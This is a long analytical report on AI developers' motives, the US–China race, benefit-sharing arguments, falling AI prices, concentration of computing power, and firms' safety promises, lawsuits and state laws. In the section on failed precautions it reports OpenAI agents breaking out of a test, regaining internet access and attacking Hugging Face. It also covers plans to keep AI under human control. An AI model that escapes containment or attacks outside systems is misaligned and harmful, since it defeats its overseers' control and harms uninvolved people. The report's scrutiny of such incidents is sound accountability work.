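American politicians and executives often describe AI as a race against China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives several examples, including a congressional commission's 2024 recommendation of a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and President Donald Trump's statement "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In August 2026 Zuckerberg published a statement of Meta's aims called *The future is for everyone*, which recommends "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals." A company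 could help people in China while trying to slow their government, but that would be a narrower promise than the title suggests.

Aguirre found surprisingly little justification for the new Manhattan Project in the commission's report. He also thinks companies use the rivalry with China to fend off regulation. Meta, for instance, argued that it should strengthen America's lead by releasing its most powerful models openly, although America's rivals would have gotten them too.

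Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. China's main AI policy of 2025, AI Plus, supports that view because it sets targets for how widely industry, government and households should use AI, an approach close to the diffusion strategy Jeffrey Ding recommends. But Chinese companies may have other plans. The founder of DeepSeek, the best known of them, has described AGI as its goal, and in October 2026 the company was close to raising $12 billion. A government could also hide a military programme, as the United States did in the 1940s.

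A country that isn't racing to build advanced AI may start if it believes its rival will gain a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues argue that AI makes such fears worse because nobody can count it the way they count missiles, so each side may misjudge who is ahead. They warn that the United States could lose the race it has announced, that either side might start a war to avoid falling behind, and that both could lose control of the AI they build. If both lost control, there would be no winner for the technology to serve, as Vinge argued in 1993.

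Governments also put money into AI companies. MGX, a fund backed by Abu Dhabi's government, has invested in OpenAI and was one of the first funders of Stargate, a $500 billion plan to build data centres in the United States. Humain, owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, put $3 billion into xAI in February 2026 and was due to receive shares in SpaceX in exchange. OpenAI has written that it wants to make sure "democratic AI wins over authoritarian AI," but it depends partly on money from unelected rulers.

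### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic and the US government fought over who decides how the military may use AI. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, then sanctioned the company under two laws meant to protect government supply chains, according to askhoma's *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*.

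Courts have ruled differently on the two sanctions. In August a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for what Anthropic had said. In September an appeals court upheld the other, two to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

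The dispute is some evidence against a purely selfish motive, because Anthropic risked losing a very large customer over limits that brought it no direct income. The limits may have helped it in other ways, such as by attracting employees who care about them. Neither outcome is reassuring about who will control the technology. If the company wins, a few executives decide which military uses are acceptable, and they can change their minds, as Google's did in 2025 when they dropped a 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons. If the government wins, officials can use the technology for anything the law doesn't forbid. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, which organised the Asilomar conference, wants Congress to settle the matter. He wrote in February 2026 that people's rights "must not be at the mercy of a company's internal policy."

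### Does everyone have a claim on the benefits?

Companies have mostly presented universal benefit as something they choose to provide, but Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that companies owe it. In their view, everyone has a claim to benefit materially from technology that is transformative and beneficial, and an opportunity to benefit isn't enough. Gabriel works at Google DeepMind, so the argument would place obligations on his own employer.

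Gabriel and Kasirzadeh start with human rights. The Universal Declaration of 1948 includes a right to share in the benefits of science, and people increasingly need technology to obtain health care and education. This argument is strong where people are desperate, but it no longer applies once their basic needs are met. It also applies mainly to governments, although Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think that when governments fail, the duty passes to whoever is able to help. They accept that most uses of AI are not yet necessary for anyone's rights.

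A second argument has no such upper limit. It holds that if people can do something extraordinarily good with little sacrifice to themselves, they ought to do it. An obvious objection is that advanced AI is very expensive to build. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that the expense is small compared with the good AI could do, but by that reasoning even a ruinous sacrifice counts as small if enough people benefit. They acknowledge that some philosophers consider the absolute size of the sacrifice instead.

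The third argument is about luck. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before the age of five than one born in a rich country, and neither child has done anything to deserve the difference. Those who control a technology that strongly affects people's prospects should therefore use it to make those prospects fairer. A critic could agree that this inequality is unfair and still deny that AI companies have a duty to correct it, since they didn't cause it. The critic could also ask why companies should share technology when governments could transfer money. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that governments mostly aren't transferring it.

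The fourth argument fits AI particularly well. Every invention draws on knowledge built up over centuries and on today's publicly funded schools, power grids and research. AI developers actively collect enormous amounts of public knowledge to train models that they sell, so the philosopher Robert Nozick's objection that people who passively receive a benefit don't have to pay for it doesn't apply to them. It is less clear that they owe something to everyone. A farmer on a remote island, for example, may have contributed nothing to AI. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply mainly that nobody can work out who contributed what, so the practical solution is to include everyone.

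Their last argument concerns the world economy, whose trade rules and property laws often favour rich countries and shape the lives of people who never agreed to them. AI developers profit from this system and could do something about its unfairness, so they share the responsibility to correct it. Unlike the argument from luck, this one depends on a disputed view of why poor countries are poor.

Developers have their own claims to the benefits of AI. They contribute more than other people do, take financial risks, and may stop investing if they can't expect a return. The Universal Declaration also protects the interests of people who create scientific work. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept all of this and conclude that developers may receive more than others, but they reject a right to keep the whole benefit. Some libertarians defend such a right on the grounds that people own what they make.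 Gabriel and Kasirzadeh respond that one person's labour can't by itself oblige everyone else to stay away from the result, especially when many others helped to produce it.

They leave open how much developers owe and how they should pay. Free or cheap services could be enough, as could a Windfall Trust that paid part of AI's profits to everyone alive. If Nordhaus is roughly right that innovators already keep only a small part of the value they create, the demand may be less radical than it sounds. It would mostly affect people too poor to be customers. Their claim concerns only the benefits of AI, not control over it.

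### Can rivalry and goodwill coexist?

People who build AI may want to beat their competitors and also want everyone to benefit. Volvo expected safer cars to sell, and its seat belt still saved lives. Aguirre describes similarly mixed motives in AI. He says many researchers began out of curiosity and a hope of curing diseases, and he accepts that some of those now building AGI are altruistic. But he says companies also see a chance to replace workers across a world economy of about $100 trillion a year, and he thinks each company believes it would be the best one to hold the power AGI brings. OpenAI expressed both motives in its charter, where it promised to serve humanity and defined AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

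Racing is weak evidence of a company's motives, since even an altruistic developer may race if it expects a rival to go ahead. Public statements are weak evidence too, because selfish and sincere companies would publish much the same ones. Private records are more useful because they are less likely to be written to impress the public. The Musk trial, for example, made public Brockman's diaries, as well as messages between Musk and Zuckerberg about a joint bid for OpenAI.

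What people give up is even stronger evidence of their motives. At Anthropic's IPO price, the founders' stakes were worth nearly $150 billion, and they have promised to give 80 percent to charity. That would be about $120 billion, leaving them around $4 billion each. The pledge is hard to explain by a desire for wealth, although they would still be extremely rich. It doesn't rule out a desire for power, because giving away shares doesn't reduce their 50.1 percent of the votes. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* quotes a November 2026 open letter in which critics called the share sale a "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of greater good."

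To test whether developers want power, we would have to see whether they give up control when doing so is against their interests. Anthropic's founders would pass this test if they let the trustees appoint directors whom the founders strongly opposed. OpenAI set itself a test when it promised to stop competing with any careful rival that was close to AGI and to assist it instead. OpenAI decides which rivals are careful enough, and it is still competing.

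## How widely AI's gains have spread so far

AI has reached the public much faster than electricity did. Most American farms still had no electricity nearly half a century after Edison opened his New York power station. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by September 2026 the company had around one billion users, about one person in eight, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) from Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI. A user count is a crude measure of gain, because someone who asks for a recipe once a month counts as much as a programmer who uses AI all day.

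### How fast the price has fallen

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, measured the lowest cost at which any AI model could reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, the lowest cost of scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science was about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model did equally well for $0.0004 a question.

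The price of a new AI ability falls about 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers can briefly charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* concludes that even a company with the best model may struggle to make large profits from such a short lead. By comparison, Nordhaus estimates that an average innovator's extra profit shrinks by only a fifth each year.

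*The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier studies that estimated the annual fall in price at anywhere from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold, depending on the test and the level of performance. It also finds that the price of running the most advanced models has risen 3- to 18-fold a year. Someone content with last year's abilities therefore pays far less than before, while a company that always wants the best model may pay more.

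In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, the economist Nils Lehr wrote that investors have been covering AI companies' losses, so part of the fall in price may be a subsidy. But a subsidy could explain only a little of it. Even if OpenAI sold the newer model at a tenth of its cost, the cost of answering a science question would still have fallen more than 70-fold. A stronger objection, from another reader, is that businesses also pay for failed attempts and for people to check the results. If a task needs $10 of AI and $40 of checking, free AI would make it only 20 percent cheaper.

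### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models add to the pressure on prices, and the best of them are Chinese. Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models, which are available only through a developer's own service or its partners, by an average of four months. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 in April, five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed its score. The average gap was 8 points on Epoch's capabilities index. The best score rises by about 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, so gaining 8 points would take nearly seven months.

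The lag also depends on the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a longer lag for cybersecurity, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a similar result from the UK's AI Security Institute. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a longer lag when the questions are private, probably because developers can train their models for public tests.

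| What the test covers | Lag of open-weight models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General capability | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Cybersecurity | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
| Cybersecurity | 4–7 months | UK AI Security Institute, via Semafor |
| Various skills, public questions | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Various skills, private questions | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

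These models are now useful for paid work despite a lag of several months. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that the newest ones can do many of the coding and other tasks that brought Anthropic's revenue above $65 billion a year. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two committees in the US House of Representatives reported that the American companies Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor use Chinese models, which are cheap and easy to adapt. Attackers can download them too. Epoch AI used one to turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack.

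All these comparisons leave out models that the leading companies have not released. If a company uses a model internally for three months before selling it, a four-month lag measured from public release is actually seven months. Sometimes a developer gives a model only to chosen partners. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding security flaws, to a few dozen organisations so that they could repair their software first. This was a sensible precaution, but it let one company decide which organisations got the early protection.

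### What users gain and what developers earn

The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson tried to measure what AI is worth to consumers, many of whom use it for free. They offered Americans money to give up generative AI for a month, and the average user wanted $98. Over a year, with about 82 million adult users, that came to roughly $97 billion for 2024. This was about 14 times the roughly $7 billion that OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google earned from generative AI in the United States that year. The estimate excludes any harm to other people, and a few enthusiasts may account for much of the average.

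Developers' revenue has grown enormously since then, and much of it now comes from businesses, so the ratio for 2024 may no longer hold. *Fortune* reported that Anthropic alone had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Its customers may still have gained more than it did. If a business pays $100 for AI that saves it $500, the developer receives $100 and the business is $400 better off. Competition may then force the business to pass some of that gain on in lower prices, or its shareholders may keep it all.

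Much of a developer's revenue also goes to its suppliers. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the same quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The money went largely to other very big companies, including Google and Amazon.

The value of the owners' shares is a better sign of what they expect to keep. Miller notes in *The chip war's next battleground* that Anthropic was worth more than $1 trillion when it went public. If the company could keep only 2.2 percent of its technology's value to society, Nordhaus's figure, the technology would have to be worth about $45 trillion to justify that price. Investors evidently expect either that the technology will be extraordinarily valuable or that the company will keep a much larger share than usual.

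### Who owns the computing power

Far fewer people own the machines that run AI than use AI. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google had about a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), while all Chinese companies together had just over 5 percent. The Chinese figure leaves out capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad and smuggled chips, which may make up a third of China's computing power.

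The imbalance between countries is growing. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72 percent of new AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. The American share reached 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch's data. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country.

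The owners of AI hardware rent much of it out, so its use is less concentrated than its ownership. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI estimates that the five leading American developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, though their share may grow. Other companies and researchers used the rest, but most of them also depend on terms set by a few cloud companies.

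Joining the leading group is becoming harder. The cost of training the most advanced models has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, the successor to a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $43 billion in three years. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend $745 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, and three of them had signed long-term contracts for another $900 billion, according to a *Financial Times* analysis reported in The Insider's *Google, Amazon, Microsoft и Meta с 2023 года вложили в ИИ-инфраструктуру*. Fewer companies can therefore afford to develop new abilities, even as old ones get cheaper to copy.

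The leading companies can still lose ground to one another. In September 2025 Frey estimated that Microsoft and OpenAI held about 70 percent of the commercial market for language models, but Anthropic's growth has since made that lead hard to sustain. Frey worries more that concentration could reduce the total gain from AI, as well as the number of people who share in it, because breakthroughs come from many people trying different approaches. Competition among five companies with similar plans would only partly address that worry.

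### Can AI explain the fall in labour's share?

American workers are getting an unusually small share of the country's income. *International Business Times* reported in December 2026 that in the third quarter, employees' pay and benefits were 49.6 percent of gross domestic income, the total income from production in the country. That put 2026 on course to be the first year below 50 percent since records began in 1929.

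AI can't have caused most of the decline. The share was about 58 percent in 1970 and had fallen to roughly 52 percent by 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. If companies had replaced workers with AI on a large scale since then, output per hour should have risen quickly, because fewer people would be producing the same amount. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that it rose by 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, at the low end of the range for the previous two years. Only about a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to the Census Bureau.

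AI may also have lowered labour's share by raising the profits of companies that sell chips and computing power. Suppose national income is $32 trillion and workers receive half of it. If these companies earn an additional $320 billion and nobody's pay changes, labour's share drops to 49.5 percent because all of the new income goes to the companies' owners. Rents and interest also affect the share, so we can't tell from the 2026 figure alone how much AI contributed or how long the decline will last. In Allen's estimates for Britain, labour's share also fell to around half during the industrial revolution and had recovered by 1900.

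### Why low prices may not last

The companies that build data centres will eventually want to earn back what they spent. According to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*, the five largest American cloud companies have been increasing their infrastructure spending by about 70 percent a year, while the cash from their businesses has been growing by about 23 percent. By mid-2026, the four companies in the *Financial Times* analysis had a combined $7 billion a quarter left after investment, the least in a decade.

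If the equipment AI companies buy in 2026 lasts six years on average, they will have to earn about $124 billion a year from it, after running costs, to break even. That is $124 a year for each of a billion users, before counting the equipment the companies buy in 2027. The money might come from business customers, advertisers or higher prices. They might also never earn that much, in which case their investors will have paid for other people's cheap AI, much as investors in the 1990s lost fortunes on fibre-optic cables that later made the internet cheaper.

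Developers are losing money too, but their prices are not always far below cost. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, about 3 percent of revenue, which it attributed mainly to expensive short-term computing contracts. Raising prices by about 3 percent would have covered the loss if no customers had left. A developer with hundreds of millions of free users has a larger gap between revenue and costs.

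Competition limits how much developers can charge later. If Anthropic doubled its prices, many customers could switch to an open-weight model. But this depends on developers continuing to release good open-weight models, and Epoch AI lists some of Alibaba's stronger models, such as Qwen 3.6 Plus, as available only through a paid service.

Governments can also cut off access. On 19 November 2026, the United States began requiring licences for most shipments of advanced AI chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, according to The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). The United States also requires a licence to send such chips to any data centre worldwide that gives Chinese companies more computing power than about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports that an American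 think tank had expected rented foreign computers to supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026.

American users of Chinese models could lose access as well. The House committee chairs want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and Chinese developers told reporters they fear a wider ban. A company that has already downloaded a model would still have a working copy but might not be allowed to use it or download the next version.

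### Acemoglu on the direction of AI

Someone can gain from cheap AI as a consumer and lose more as a worker. In Prospect's *AI’s biggest secret* (2025), Acemoglu argues that a small group of companies and executives is choosing the direction of AI to make money and increase its power over everyone else. He describes four linked choices: the companies pursue AGI instead of tools that extend people's abilities, automate tasks more than they create new ones for workers, prefer huge general models to specialised ones, and treat AI as a contest between the United States and China.

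Acemoglu's alternative comes from the computer scientist J.C.R. Licklider, who in 1960 imagined people and computers thinking together as partners. The mouse, hypertext and the internet grew out of similar ideas. Acemoglu again blames companies' habit of selling automation, and adds that they profit from advertising and from data they collect without payment. He considers ideology at least as important. In his view, the belief that machines should surpass people often conceals a wish for the few who control the machines to rule the rest.

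The spending figures support the claim that a few companies are choosing AI's direction, but they don't show that the choice is bad for everyone else. Acemoglu wrote in June 2025 that, apart from coding, general models had produced few applications that were particularly useful to businesses. Businesses have since spent tens of billions of dollars on general models, so companies may prefer them simply because they work. The choice between general and specialised models is also less stark than he suggests. AlphaFold, his main example of a successful specialised model, predicts the shapes of proteins and came from Google DeepMind, which is also trying to build AGI.

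Acemoglu's argument about automation is harder to test. An employer can use the same coding model to help programmers or to replace them, and we can't tell which is happening from the price of AI or the number of users. Acemoglu also warns that pursuing AGI could do harm even if nobody achieves it, because companies would neglect more helpful kinds of AI. Nobody can measure the value of tools that were never built, which is also true of the blocked inventions in his economic model. Open-weight models give others some chance to build such tools. A hospital or a union could adapt one for its own purposes, but it would have to start from a general model that a large company designed.

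Acemoglu proposes changing the direction of AI by taxing digital advertising, paying people for their data, and ending tax rules that favour machines over workers. All three would affect what companies find profitable, regardless of what their executives believe.

### Rich and poor countries

Use is uneven between countries, though less so than ownership. Microsoft estimated that 24.7 percent of working-age people in the richer countries of the "Global North" used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 14.1 percent in the "Global South". In the first half of the year, the figures were 22.9 and 13.1 percent. Both shares grew by about 8 percent, so the relative gap barely changed.

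Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* points out that cheaper technology doesn't guarantee lower prices for users or wider access, and that poorer countries also need skills, institutions and infrastructure to benefit. This is close to Ding's view of how general-purpose technologies make countries richer. Most countries also have to adopt a technology designed elsewhere and sold on terms set elsewhere.

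Some people therefore want international agreements to share AI's benefits. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, support the goal but expect such agreements, on present trends, to reinforce the concentration of power. The United States or China could offer access to AI to win allies, much as they do with foreign aid, and the recipients would become dependent on them. Earlier agreements are not encouraging. Poorer countries have supplied genetic material for medical research but usually haven't received a fair share of the resulting products, and they remain far behind in space technology despite the UN's call to explore space for everyone's benefit.

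Wiaterek and Snoeij see several obstacles to spreading AI's gains more widely. Governments guard it because it has military uses, and there are no common rules for sharing it. Private companies lead its development and see little profit in poor countries, many of which lack the necessary infrastructure and training. Falling prices have made simple uses more affordable, but they give poorer countries no say over the technology.

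One way to get a say would be to bargain with the companies. Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest that India could lead such an effort, because it was OpenAI's second-largest market in 2025. India could demand help with building its own advanced AI as well as access to American models. American companies want Indian customers. In November 2025 OpenAI began offering people in India a free year of one of its paid subscriptions, after which it could charge them.

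## How AI developers treat risks that fall on others

AI companies can neglect harm to outsiders even if nobody working there wants to hurt anyone. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a market failure. Many of AI's harms fall on people who are neither its makers nor its customers, and some harms appear late or are hard to trace. If someone uses a model to make fake sexual images of a classmate, the classmate suffers and the developer loses almost nothing. Competition makes the problem worse, as it does in most of the race models. Courts could correct these incentives, but it is unclear who is liable when one company trains a model, a second builds a product on it and a user misuses the product.

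This analysis gives reasons to expect neglect but doesn't measure it. Bengio and colleagues, with guidance from more than 100 experts, found little evidence about how well companies' precautions work, partly because incidents are rarely reported. They also found no established way for outsiders to check, before a model's release, whether its developer is right to judge a risk acceptable. The more useful evidence is what companies have promised, which promises they have kept, and what they have paid for.

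### Promises that came to depend on rivals

In September 2023 Anthropic became the first company to publish a safety framework, a document that lists dangerous abilities a model might acquire and the precautions the company will take if it does. One such ability is helping people with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. Eleven other companies have since published frameworks. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's first version, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind.

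| Date | What Anthropic changed |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | It promised to pause if necessary, except in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. |
| October 2024 | It widened the exception. It could now lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent ones. |
| May 2025 | It stopped requiring its current security standard to protect models from sophisticated insiders. |
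| February 2026 | It dropped the promise to pause and began to publish regular reports on the overall risk from its models. |
| April 2026 | It let its Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of those reports. |

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the February 2026 change to a collective action problem. If one company paused and others didn't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace." Anthropic therefore lists the precautions it thinks the whole industry needs, but adds that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen.

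Anthropic still promises to delay a very capable model in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model. This promise lapses once a rival is close behind, which is when some models of AI races predict the most danger. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor at or near the same level can show that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, in which case Anthropic will match them. If every company made only this second promise and none had yet contained the risk, none would have to wait. Anthropic also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

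Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review for the research organisation GovAI, disliked the new policy at first but came to prefer it. The old one gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had become dangerous, because admitting it would have triggered expensive precautions or a pause. Anthropic also kept all its existing safeguards. It gave up promises about the future, including protection against theft by the most capable states, which is now only a recommendation for the industry. Williams and Freund had doubted that Anthropic would ever really pause, but they think a pause would have been a credible warning to everyone else, and that a report calling the risk unacceptable will not have the same effect if the company carries on.

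OpenAI made its risk framework more flexible in April 2025. According to TechRider.ro's *Manipularea și dezinformarea, eliminate de OpenAI din lista riscurilor critice*, it had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk. The new version allowed it to release a high-risk model with suitable safeguards, and left open releasing a critical-risk one if a rival had already released something similar. OpenAI also stopped testing models before release for their ability to manipulate people, and planned to rely on terms of use and monitoring instead. One safety researcher thought this reasonable because such harm is hard to measure in advance. But a developer also has little reason to prevent this harm, since it would be spread across millions of voters who could hardly trace it to a particular model.

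OpenAI had already broken a promise about computing power. In July 2023 it said that over the next four years it would devote 20 percent of what it had secured so far to research on controlling superintelligence. It disbanded the team in charge within a year, and *Fortune* reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to that share.

The remaining promises mostly cover precautions that companies already take. As more expensive precautions came closer to being required, both companies made them depend on what their rivals do.

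### Precautions that companies paid for

Developers have lost time or sales by taking some precautions. In 2025 several companies could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons, so before release they added safeguards that mostly protect people who are not their customers. In October 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. In September 2026 OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models to work on safety and security. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

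In November 2026 Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It also said it would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model for research meant to make later ones more capable. TechTrenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can tell when the work is good enough. Anthropic's products came out on time, and its shares rose about 7 percent on the day the delay became news, though index funds also had to buy the shares that day.

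The newsletter nevertheless accepts that the delay was real, because Anthropic had mentioned one in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Anthropic warned investors there that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors." The prospectus is better evidence than a blog post, but a six-week delay is a small sacrifice if rivals are more than six weeks behind.

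Anthropic has also reported that 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research and development in one week of July 2026 went to safety, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). Gan's race model assumes a similar share, 5 percent, and racing labs in that model still face a high risk of catastrophe. One week may not be typical, and a company can choose what to count as safety. Safety research also helps to make a model that customers can rely on, so not all of the 6 percent is a sacrifice for other people.

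Failed precautions can also harm people who never agreed to the risk. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test, regained access to the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) describes more than 17,000 separate actions over a weekend, which Hugging Face reported to law enforcement. The group mainly criticises choices that OpenAI's employees made, such as how closely to supervise an unreleased model of unknown ability and how soon to resume testing it. The OpenAI Foundation kept full control over these decisions in the 2025 reorganisation, so the group argues that the Foundation must answer for them.

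### How outsiders rate the companies

The Future of Life Institute regularly asks independent experts to grade AI companies on safety. For its December 2025 index, the experts considered 35 indicators in six areas, such as how a company assesses risks, what it discloses and how it is governed. They relied on public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while xAI, Meta and three Chinese companies got a D or slightly lower. No company scored better than a D for its plans to prevent AI from escaping human control.

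The Institute campaigns for strict limits on AI, and a company that writes a lot about safety can get good grades without being safer. The grades also predate the changes of 2026. They are more useful for comparing companies than for measuring risk. Developers facing the same competition and similar laws got quite different grades, so competition doesn't fully determine how careful a company is.

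### Lobbying and state laws

Developers have spent heavily on both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes state regulation of AI, raised $125 million in 2025 from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. *The New York Times* reported in February 2026 that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state elections. That month, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safety rules.

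The first major fight was over California's SB 1047, which would have let the state sue developers whose models caused catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. After the bill was amended, Anthropic wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, but the governor vetoed the bill in 2024. Its successor, SB 53, mostly requires disclosure. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, while Meta and OpenAI lobbied against it. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act only after the legislature agreed to weaken it, and OpenAI and Anthropic then welcomed it.

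| Law | In force from | Main duties of large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, and an independent audit every year from 2028 |

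Williams and Freund point out that the California and New York laws built on the companies' own frameworks. A legislature can therefore make a voluntary promise binding, but there is less to enforce if the company has already weakened the promise. The law firm Morrison Foerster reported in July 2026 that Illinois was the first state to require such audits.

The penalties are small. A first violation of the RAISE Act can cost a developer up to $1 million, about what Anthropic earned every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. A company that has trained one larger model remains subject to the law, but it may not have to publish a report before releasing smaller ones, however capable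 they are.

In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* went much further, proposing that governments be able to block dangerous models and that fines depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. A fine of 1 percent on annual revenue of $65 billion would be $650 million. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to lock in its dominance. That worry has some basis, because a $10 million test is a trivial expense for Anthropic but could ruin a start-up. The state laws largely avoid this problem by placing their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

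Private agreements between the government and the largest companies are harder to defend. In August 2026 the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others to discuss how it would regulate frontier models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that smaller developers were unhappy because the government would not publish the rules. The people who bear the risks could not see them either. Several organisations argued in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that Congress needed to see the rules to write its own.

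### Lawsuits and compulsory insurance

Lawsuits can make a developer pay for harm even where no AI-specific law exists. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed in October. According to Tech Policy Press, they allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits. The company says it has built strong protections for young users and wants to work with the states on industry-wide rules.

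If the states win, OpenAI and its rivals will have a stronger reason to prevent such harm. Most of the alleged victims were users or people close to them, and their conversations with ChatGPT left a record. But it would be much harder to show in court that one model among several had helped to cause an epidemic or a financial crisis. A court also can't collect more than a company owns. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it could cause more harm than it could pay for.

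Compulsory insurance is one possible remedy. Suppose a developer owns $100 billion and has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $500 billion of harm. It can lose only what it owns, so its expected loss is $1 billion a year. Halving the risk would prevent $2.5 billion of expected harm a year but save the developer only $500 million, so it wouldn't spend $1 billion a year to do it. If the law made it insure the full $500 billion, a fair premium would be $5 billion a year, and halving the risk would cut that premium by $2.5 billion.

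Insurance makes a developer more careful only if the insurer can tell how careful the developer is. Otherwise the premium stays at $5 billion whatever the developer does, and the developer has even less reason to be careful than it had without insurance, because it no longer stands to lose its own $100 billion. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes insurers that enforced safety codes and paid for safety research, but also some that charged too little to win customers or encouraged customers to hide information. Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that hit outsiders. Developers already have a reason to prevent accidents that hurt customers, because customers can leave.

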